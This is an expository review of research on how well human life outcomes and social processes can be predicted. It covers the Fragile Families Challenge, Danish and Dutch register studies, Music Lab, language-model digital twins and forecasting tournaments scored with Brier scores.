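| Outcome at age 15 | Best holdout R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| School grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
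| Job loss | 0.03 | 1.5% |

An R² of 0.2 shrinks the typical error by only about 11%, because R² compares squared errors and the typical error therefore falls by a fraction of 1 − √(1 − R²). If guessing the average typically misses a teenager's grades by 0.7 points on a four-point scale, a model with an R² of 0.2 would miss by 0.63 points. The winning scores are also slightly inflated, since the organisers used the same holdout data to pick each winner and to score it.

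The organisers built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age 9. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this benchmark, although many of them used complex machine learning on thousands of variables. Many of the other entries did worse than the benchmark.

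The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them hardly improved accuracy. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and only weakly on the team. For eviction, job training and job loss, the large errors were for families that experienced the event. Agreement among the teams was therefore a poor sign of accuracy, as it can be among runs of a weather simulation.

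### Hundreds of other outcomes

Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers might have picked unusually difficult ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, checked this by predicting 484 age-15 outcomes in the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

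A few outcomes were much more predictable. The highest R², 0.63, was for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent. R² was 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes mostly change slowly or follow a regular course, so a measurement at age 9 still helps predict the value at 15, much as today's sea temperature helps predict next month's.

Cantrell and colleagues also borrowed the meteorologists' idea of skill, the gain over a simple reference forecast. Their reference was a model with a single, automatically selected variable. The complex models improved on its R² by a median of 0.01. For height, the gain was about 0.3 over a model that used only the child's sex, but a two-variable model that added the child's height percentile at age 9 nearly matched the complex one.

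Outcomes that combined several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than others, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual answers, which may partly explain why material hardship, an average of answers to 11 questions, was the most predictable outcome in the original challenge.

The study used standard methods and only half of the available families, so better methods or more data could raise its estimates somewhat. But on the outcomes that both studies covered, its models scored about as well as the challenge's winners, which suggests that automation didn't reduce accuracy much. The six original outcomes were fairly typical of this survey, though perhaps a little easier to predict than most.

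### Interviews with the families

Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They focused on school grades and chose many teenagers whose grades were far above or below the winning algorithm's prediction. The person leading each interview did not know how the teenager had done.

The researchers traced the irreducible error, which is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data, to three sources. One is events after the last measurement, which can be ordinary. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him. During the term when his grades were measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but his was 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in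 the basement, and his grades recovered.

Another source of error is facts that the survey could have covered but didn't, such as the neighbour who got a girl ready for school. The third is coarse measurement. At age 9, a girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm couldn't distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant. It predicted a grade average of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

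Adding a few survey questions would not have solved the problem, because the factors that mattered were often specific to one family, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a tenant's son. A survey that tried to capture all such factors would lead to learning error, the gap between a prediction and the true average for similar people. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from about 2,000 families.

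"More data" can therefore mean different things, with different effects:

| Change to the data | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Stays the same | Falls |
| More facts about each person | Falls | May rise |
| Both | Falls | May rise or fall |

The interviews are better at suggesting causes than proving them. A family asked to explain a bad year will usually find a reason, but other children may have lived through the same thing with no effect on their grades. Interviews with 40 families also can't show how much of the unexplained variation comes from each source. That requires larger datasets, in which researchers can vary the number of people and the kind of facts separately.

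### Danish registers and life2vec

Government registers contain far more people than any survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used Danish records from 2008 to 2015 of jobs, incomes, places of residence and hospital visits, dated to the day. They contrasted their results with the 160-team challenge and wrote that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible".

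Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a text. Each record becomes a short sentence in an artificial language. The sentence for a salary payment, for example, includes the industry, town and income level. The researchers first trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to fill in missing words and recognise the right order of events. They then trained it further to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016.

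Life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between a yes-or-no prediction and what happened, adjusted for people whose outcome is unknown. An older kind of neural network scored 0.37 on the same data, logistic regression 0.15 and actuarial life tables 0.06. More data helped, since a version of life2vec without health records scored only 0.32.

The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives life2vec's accuracy as 79%, on a scale where predicting that everyone survives scores 50%. Together, the published scores imply that life2vec caught roughly 70% of the deaths in its test sample, and that only about a third of the people it flagged died. The flag's correlation of 0.41 with death means that it accounts for about 17% of the variance (0.41²), which is close to the challenge's best result for grades. The probabilities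 behind the flag may hold somewhat more information, and death is a different outcome from grades, but the contrast with the earlier challenge is still much smaller than the quoted claim suggests.

The model also correctly predicted a smaller share of deaths with each year after the forecast date. Deaths among people it had rated as having a very low risk of death included two from accidents, one from a heart attack and one from brain cancer. The same approach scored only 0.17 for predicting emigration.

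### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Dutch PreFer challenge tested the "more data" objection more directly by setting the same task on a survey and on national registers. Teams used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. The design paper, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), describes the survey as "wide", covering many topics, and the registers as "long", covering the whole population.

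Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report the results of 147 researchers' attempts. They scored predictions by F1, which combines recall (the share of actual parents whom the model found) with precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

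| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in training data | 987 | about 4 million |
| Recall of best model | 66% | 64% |
| Precision of best model | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After the researchers matched the birth rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, only slightly above the other model's 0.59. But when they ran both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error, even though it used data from a thousand respondents and the other model used four million records.

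The survey's main advantage was a question about whether and when people intended to have a child. Tax and housing records contain only indirect evidence of such plans. A model that used only the answers to this question scored 0.64, and most of the teams' survey models did not beat it.

Adding more people to the training data helped little beyond about 100,000 cases for the register model and about 1,000 for the survey model. But adding a different kind of data, the register model's predictions, as an extra variable in the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the cases where both were available.

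More elaborate models didn't help either. A fine-tuned version of life2vec and a fine-tuned large language model each scored 0.57 on the registers, just below the 0.59 of a conventional method that combines many decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But the teams worked in 2024 with limited time and computing power, and today's AI systems might extract more from the same records.

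### How much of the error is chance?

PreFer has an advantage over most studies of this kind because doctors know a good deal about the role of chance in having a baby. Sivak and colleagues used this knowledge to estimate an upper limit on predictive accuracy. They simulated people whose outcomes depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, and the simulation drew at random whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Some couples also had an unplanned child because contraception failed. The researchers then fitted a model that included every factor except luck.

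For the survey, this model reached an F1 of 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of births in the Netherlands that are unplanned. The best real model scored 0.76, so biological chance explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

The ceiling could be too high because the simulation assumes that nobody changes their mind, separates or stops trying, all of which would make real births harder to predict. It could also be too low because some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between people of the same age, might be measurable. Sivak and colleagues think the necessary data, down to events in individual cells, will probably remain unavailable, so most of this error can't be removed in practice, even if it could be in principle.

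### Language models trained on life histories

More recently, researchers have turned records into ordinary language so that they can use models already trained on text. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found this effective for predicting house moves, partly because text can accommodate codes that change over the years. In *LifeSentence* (2026), a language model trained on panel surveys predicted the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen. It got both right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model.

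This is a real improvement, but on an easier question than the one the 160 teams faced. The next event may be only months away, and some events, such as finishing school, follow a timetable. Accuracy was lowest for people in their twenties, when a lot happens in a short time. Errors would build up quickly if a planner chained such predictions to simulate a whole life. If each prediction had an independent 35% chance of being right, three in a row would all be right about 4% of the time.

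### A practical limit, not proof of chaos

Missing data, true randomness and imperfect models can also keep R² low, so these results don't show that human lives are chaotic. For example, an illness that depends entirely on one untested gene would look unpredictable in survey data, but a blood test would make it predictable decades ahead. Measurement error in the outcome also lowers R², and teenagers in the Fragile Families study reported their own grades.

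Evidence of chaos would have to show that small differences grow, as twin experiments do for weather models. Two children with identical survey answers may already lead very different lives, as Hennessey's case shows, so a large difference between them later may not have grown from a small one. A challenge also usually measures error at only one lead time, which can't show whether error grows. Life2vec predicts later deaths less successfully, which is consistent with chaos but equally consistent with new illnesses and accidents that occur at random.

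A better test would vary how precisely researchers measure the starting state. In a chaotic system that obeys the logarithmic law, each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time. If a model is missing a cause, adding one variable can improve forecasts at every lead time. The fertility question in the Dutch survey looks more like a missing cause than a gain in precision. Some unpredictability may also arise when people influence one another, and researchers can study this only by running the same social process several times.

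*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise argues that the Fragile Families results support a narrower conclusion than that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The conclusion is that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. Later studies strengthen this conclusion by extending it to hundreds of outcomes and a second country, and the Dutch results suggest that simply adding more people to the data won't improve predictions much.

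### Average effects without individual forecasts

Many planners don't need to know what will happen to a particular person. A ministry deciding whether to fund a tutoring programme wants to know the programme's average effect on grades, in which individual luck largely cancels out.

Suppose the programme raises grades by 0.2 standard deviations, and the ministry assigns pupils to it at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the trial needs

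n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

With about 390 pupils in each group, the ministry can learn that the programme works, even though nobody can predict any one pupil's grades. If grades follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pupil from the programme does better than one from outside it only 56% of the time. Predicting pupils' grades from their group alone gives an R² of about 0.01.

Even poor predictions of individual outcomes can reduce the number of pupils the trial needs. If the ministry predicts each pupil's grades before the programme starts, with an R² of 0.2, it can subtract the predictions from the actual grades and needs only about 315 pupils per group.

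Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, found the same contrast in lifespans. They studied 121,000 American men born in 1910 who died between 1975 and 2005. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. Yet the best model, which used 1940 census data such as education, income, race and marital status, had an R² of 0.013. The three-year gap could help a pension fund with thousands of members plan, but it would barely help a single member decide how fast to spend his savings.

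Graduates differ from other men in many other ways, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of sending more people to college. The same problem affects simulators trained on surveys or registers. A simulator might predict hardship well from a mother's marital status and still be wrong about what would happen if a policy changed that status. It can also predict individual families poorly and still get a policy's average effect right. Holdout R² measures how well a simulator predicts individual families, but a planner comparing policies needs accurate average effects, and checking those usually takes an experiment.

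Some decisions concern individuals, and the accuracy they need depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that 5% of families face eviction, and a model identifies a tenth of all families as having a 20% risk. Its R² is only about 0.05, like the challenge's best result, but that tenth contains 40% of the coming evictions. If advice costs 500 pounds per family and would prevent a loss of 5,000 pounds, then under the C/L rule that Palmer applied to frost, it is worth offering wherever the risk exceeds 10%, which includes every family in the group. A landlord who used the same model to reject tenants would turn away four families who would have kept their homes for every one that would have been evicted.

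## Rerunning social processes with real and simulated people

The Fragile Families Challenge couldn't show whether its teams lacked some crucial fact or whether the same childhood could have led to several different outcomes. We can't settle such questions from history because we see events happen only once. After an unknown band has a hit, a record company can always find something in the song to explain it, but nobody can rerun the year to see whether the song would succeed again.

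Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, write the problem as an equation. Let S stand for a product's success and Q for all its lasting qualities, which they call skill. The share of the variation in success that comes from luck is

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

Here R² is the score of an ideal forecaster who knows Q exactly. The numerator is the spread of outcomes among products with identical Q. Ordinary data contain only one outcome per product, so researchers have to estimate that spread with a model. Running parallel copies of the process lets them measure it directly, because if the same song competes in eight separate markets, the differences among its eight results can't come from the song.

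### Eight versions of a music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built such markets on a website called Music Lab. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Anyone who listened to a song had to rate it and could then download it.

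The website assigned each newcomer at random to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in a world also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero, so the eight worlds began identically and differed only in who arrived and when.

The researchers measured success by market share, m, a song's fraction of all downloads. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for S songs is

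G = Σ |m_i − m_j| / 2S, summed over every i and j

It is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets nearly every download. They measured unpredictability by averaging the difference in each song's market share between two worlds, then averaging over all songs. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another differs by four percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance even without social influence, so the researchers also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

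Social influence increased both measures. All eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Salganik, Dodds and Watts attribute this to a stronger social signal. But part of the increase may be due to list position, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. That would have helped early leaders even if nobody cared what others liked.

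They also conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. That is true of anything a record company could learn before the markets opened. Someone who knew exactly who would arrive, in what order and with what tastes could presumably have predicted more, but no planner will ever have that information. Music Lab is the closest example here of a twin experiment with real people. It shows that social influence amplifies small early differences, but it does not show that they grow exponentially, as they would in a chaotic system.

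A simple urn illustrates how early luck can become permanent. Start with one red ball and one blue ball, draw one at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share is equally likely. After n draws, the best forecast of the final share has

R² = n / (n + 2)

This is 0 at the start, 0.83 after ten draws and 0.98 after a hundred. A real market is less arbitrary because listeners also respond to quality. But the same pattern explains why a hit can be impossible to predict before its release and easy to recognise a few weeks later.

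A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false information could have the same effect. The researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. A promoter could therefore influence how well a middling song did quite reliably, without being able to predict how it would have done otherwise.

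### A ceiling for predicting what spreads

Researchers can't run parallel copies of a real market, but they can collect a great deal of data and see where prediction stops improving. Martin and colleagues tried this on Twitter by predicting how many times users would repost a link. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. The models received only information available before the first repost.

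| Information given to the model | Holdout R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the link, including its past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as follower count | almost 0.2 |
| The user's past success added | 0.42 |
| The same, only for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

A model using only the user's past success did almost as well as one using all the features. These models scored much higher than those for the Fragile Families outcomes, largely because an account that attracts many reposts this month usually attracted many last month too.

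To find out how much of the remaining error was due to luck, the researchers simulated the process on an artificial network of 7 million users. Each shared link had a reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people each sharer passes it to. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R₀, or 8 billion in all. Differences among cascades with the same starting user and R₀ could only be due to luck.

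With realistic values of R₀, and every link equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge would reach an R² of 0.93. When R₀ averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% between links, the ceiling fell to 0.60. This is surprising, since differences in quality ought to give a forecaster more to work with. The likely reason is that the variation introduces some highly infectious links, whose cascades are larger and depend more on luck. In the simplest branching process, where every user has similar numbers of contacts, the average cascade and its variance are

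average size = 1 / (1 − R₀), variance = R₀ / (1 − R₀)³

At R₀ = 0.5, the average cascade reaches 2 people, with a standard deviation of 2. At R₀ = 0.8, the average is 5 but the standard deviation is 10.

Forecasters also never know R₀ exactly. With R₀ at 0.3 for every link, raising the error in the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 30% reduced the best possible R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. This forecaster knew the network and the rules of contagion perfectly, so a better simulator would not have improved the predictions.

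Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits on R² are close to the 0.48 they achieved. Their simulations are better evidence that a limit exists than of its exact value, because the contagion model is very simple and R² depends heavily on a few enormous cascades. The content features were also crude by current standards, mostly topic labels and spam scores. A modern language model could read the linked article and might estimate its appeal better.

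Forecasts become much easier after a cascade has started. The researchers call forecasting at that stage "peeking", and excluded it because it can't help anyone decide what to create. In the urn, it corresponds to forecasting after the tenth draw.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Music Lab needed thousands of volunteers to compare a handful of worlds. Simulated people would make such experiments far cheaper, and a planner could run hundreds of worlds before choosing a policy. Researchers now simulate people by giving a language model information about a person and prompting it to answer as that person would. If the information comes from a real individual, they call the simulation a digital twin.

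Such a simulator might get the average opinion right but assign opinions to the wrong people, or predict which of two messages works better but get the size of both effects wrong. Researchers therefore need separate tests for individuals, averages and treatment effects.

Simulations of people also need to be scored against a realistic maximum, because people don't always give the same answer twice. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. Their second answers matched their first only 81% of the time. Simulations given the interview transcripts matched 69% of the original answers. Dividing 69% by 81% gives a "normalised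 accuracy" of 85%.

That figure also needs a lower reference point. In a later revision, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, always guessing the most common answer matched 59.3% of answers, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Guessing therefore has a normalised accuracy of 75% without any information about individuals.

Self-consistency is not a strict ceiling on a simulation's accuracy either. Suppose somebody gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, at random. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a simulation that always gave the usual answer would be right 90% of the time. For correlations, the corresponding maximum is the square root of the retest correlation. Retests can also overstate people's consistency, because people may remember what they said two weeks earlier. Their opinions and consistency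 would probably change more over five years, so even a perfect score on this test would not mean that a simulation could predict future attitudes.

### Accuracy for individuals

The revised results of Park and colleagues allow a comparison with both reference points:

| Task | Same guess for everyone | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and survey | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
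| Survey answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Average error in personality traits (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Average error in economic games (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The richer simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency for survey answers, and about half for personality. Demographic facts such as age, race and political ideology contributed almost nothing in either case.

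In the economic games, players made decisions about real money, such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two hours of interviews gave no advantage in these games over predicting that everyone would make the average choice. This is the most discouraging result in the table, because a planner usually cares more about what people will do than what they say.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They built twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the answer scale:

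| Simulation | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Told demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Told all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The last row has a higher correlation than the one above it but almost the same accuracy. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both. The full twins might answer 3 and 5. They would put the two people in the right order but still miss each answer by one point.

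A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people, similar to the typical result for life outcomes. Inconsistent answers can't explain a correlation this low, because even if the retest correlation were only 0.5, a perfect simulation could reach about 0.7. Newer models and different settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best.

Some published correlations look much higher because researchers calculate them differently. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates correlation across people on one question from correlation across questions for one person. The second can be high even if the simulation has no information about that person, because nearly everybody rates honesty above tax fraud. A planner who wants to know who will respond to a policy needs the correlation across people.

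Park and colleagues found that richer data could make simulations more individual. Their simulations built from demographic data had 75% agreement with a simulation of no particular person and 61% with the real person. With interviews and surveys, agreement was 64% with the generic simulation and 73% with the real person. The contrast with Peng's twins may come partly from the questions. Park's interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten, whereas Peng's studies often asked about unfamiliar situations. A planner considering a new policy usually has to predict responses to an unfamiliar situation too.

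### Accuracy for averages

Errors about individuals could cancel out in a large simulated population, as individual luck does in a trial, but only if some are too high and others too low. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. A survey of n randomly chosen people typically misses it by 1/√n standard deviations, so the simulation was about as accurate as a survey of eight people.

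Adding more twins would not have helped much. When Morris, Leff and Enns increased a simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come from sampling, it would have fallen to about 2 points. The simulation was within about two points of real polls on presidential approval and voting intentions for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

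Verasight, which published that comparison, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but other researchers have found similar problems. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

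Simulating individuals can be less accurate than asking the model about the population directly. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulated respondents with demographic profiles had three times the error of the model's direct estimate of the overall result. Prolific's business is recruiting human participants, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

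The European evidence is more favourable. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a specialised system small enough to run on a laptop. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. On new questions, about 4.7% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the simulated and real distributions to match. A general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better on those questions, at 3.3%. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, the specialised system's error on the same measure was 4.5%, only about one percentage point lower than the 5.6% error from giving every group the national result.

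### Accuracy for treatment effects

Language models have done better at predicting the effects of treatments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation remained high for experiments that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it.

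However, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley notes in a commentary on the version published in *Nature*. Bickley adds that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. Park and colleagues found even greater inflation across five experiments, where their best simulations overestimated the standardised effect by a median factor of 4.9, and simulations based on demographics did so by 8.2. Simulated people vary too little, which contributes to the inflation because a standardised effect is the difference between groups divided by the spread within them.

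If a simulation exaggerates an effect, a trial planned from its estimate can be too small to detect the real effect. The tutoring programme in the previous section had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and needed about 390 pupils per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If a simulation doubled the effect, the same formula would give 98 pupils per group, and the chance of detecting the real effect would fall to about 29%. If the simulation inflated the effect by a factor of 4.9, the formula would give 16 pupils per group, and the chance would be about 9%.

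The inflation ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 8 in these two projects, so a planner cannot correct every prediction by dividing it by the same constant. Errors for particular groups also vary. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions of experiments were somewhat more accurate for Republicans, the group for whom Pew's twins did especially badly. Correcting a simulator therefore requires results from real people on a similar task.

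Predictions are also less reliable for more complicated effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Planners often need to know about interactions, such as whether a programme helps poor families more than rich ones. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments in real-world settings with 78% accuracy, but had more difficulty with complex social issues.

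A simulator can look better than it is when it is tested on familiar experiments. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. Their digital twins showed the effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new version.

Training a model on human data makes its simulated people somewhat more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For studies left out of the training data, its predicted distributions of answers were 36% closer to the real ones than before training. Park and colleagues found that similar training reduced most distortions but didn't make choices in the economic games realistic.

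### Simulated groups over many steps

All of these tests concern people who answer separately, as in Music Lab's independent group. Societies are more like its eight worlds, where each choice affects later ones. Rathje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, asks whether groups of chatbots behave like groups of people, just as single chatbots often behave like individual people.

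Simulating individuals accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what the group will do. In a thought experiment by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a hundred people stand in a square. One will start a riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, up to a person who will join once ninety-nine are. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the riot stops at one person. Surveys of the two crowds would look almost identical, since only one answer in a hundred differs.

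Simulated populations differ from real ones by much more than that. Even with interviews and surveys, Park and colleagues' simulated people held opinions that matched their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for real people. Their answers had only 87% of the spread of real people's answers. In a group, such errors could remove the unusual people who start or resist a trend.

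Long runs may add errors of their own. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that each agent's original description loses influence as a simulation continues, so the agents may behave more and more alike. The warning was about early systems and the paper did not measure the effect, which may be weaker in newer models with better memory.

Elections provide the closest check against a real collective outcome. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated voters with the results of 14 races. The simulations missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. This comparison tested a snapshot of opinion just before a vote, and the simulated voters did not influence one another over months. None of the tests in this section ran a simulated society for years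 and compared the outcome with that of a real one.

Researchers could begin with a smaller experiment, a new version of Music Lab with unfamiliar songs and both real and simulated participants. They would mainly compare how much outcomes vary across the real worlds with how much they vary across the simulated ones. Simulated people who overreact to download counts would make the worlds differ too much, while simulated people whose tastes are too similar could make them differ too little. These errors might cancel out in one market but not in another, so the test would need several markets with different amounts of social influence.

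## Forecasting tournaments and how accuracy falls with lead time

Forecasting tournaments score predictions about society against what later happens. Contestants may use any method to give probabilities for future events, such as an election result or a change of border. Because some questions are about events further in the future than others, the scores can show how quickly accuracy falls with lead time.

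### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it falls and 0.8² = 0.64 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

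Organisers average the scores over many questions. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of f will score on average

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term disappears when f equals p, so contestants do best by stating what they believe. The second term, which is 0.16 when p = 0.8, remains even for a forecaster who knows the probability exactly. It plays the same role as irreducible error in predictions of life outcomes.

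### From one year to ten

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s because eminent analysts disagreed so deeply about where the Cold War was heading. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts barely did better than random guessing.

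The experts' accuracy fell with lead time, which the average doesn't show. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the experts beat chance most easily on questions one year ahead, and that their accuracy approached chance at three to five years. Simple rules that extended recent trends did at least as well as the experts, and formal statistical models did better. Past data therefore held information that the experts were failing to use, so the point where their accuracy neared chance was not the prediction horizon of world politics.

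Tetlock went on to co-lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of its questions looked between a month and a year ahead. The top 2% of the project's volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. This is a large gain in range, but still within a single year. Tetlock and Gardner wrote that they knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast anything beyond the very obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

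### Questions that stay predictable for decades

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later tested long-range forecasters on questions that gave them a better chance of being right. They scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, namely which states would acquire nuclear weapons and which states' borders would move.

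Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time on topics where specialists had no advantage even in short-range forecasts. A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes many years and depends on things an expert can see, such as reactors and hostile neighbours, whereas a state can break up suddenly.

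Specialist knowledge can become more useful at longer lead times. Suppose half of all countries have a 2% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and the other half have no chance. A generalist knows only the overall rate, while a specialist knows which countries are at risk.

| Lead time | Generalist's Brier score | Specialist's Brier score | Specialist's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 1% |
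| 5 years | 0.046 | 0.043 | 5% |
| 10 years | 0.083 | 0.075 | 10% |
| 25 years | 0.159 | 0.120 | 25% |

Both scores get worse over longer periods, because an event that is almost certain not to happen this year becomes a real possibility over 25 years. But the specialist's advantage grows, as long as the risky countries stay the same. A planner therefore shouldn't judge long-range forecasts by the raw score, but should compare them with the base rate (the equivalent of climatology). This comparison also matters at one year, when a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will score very well without knowing anything.

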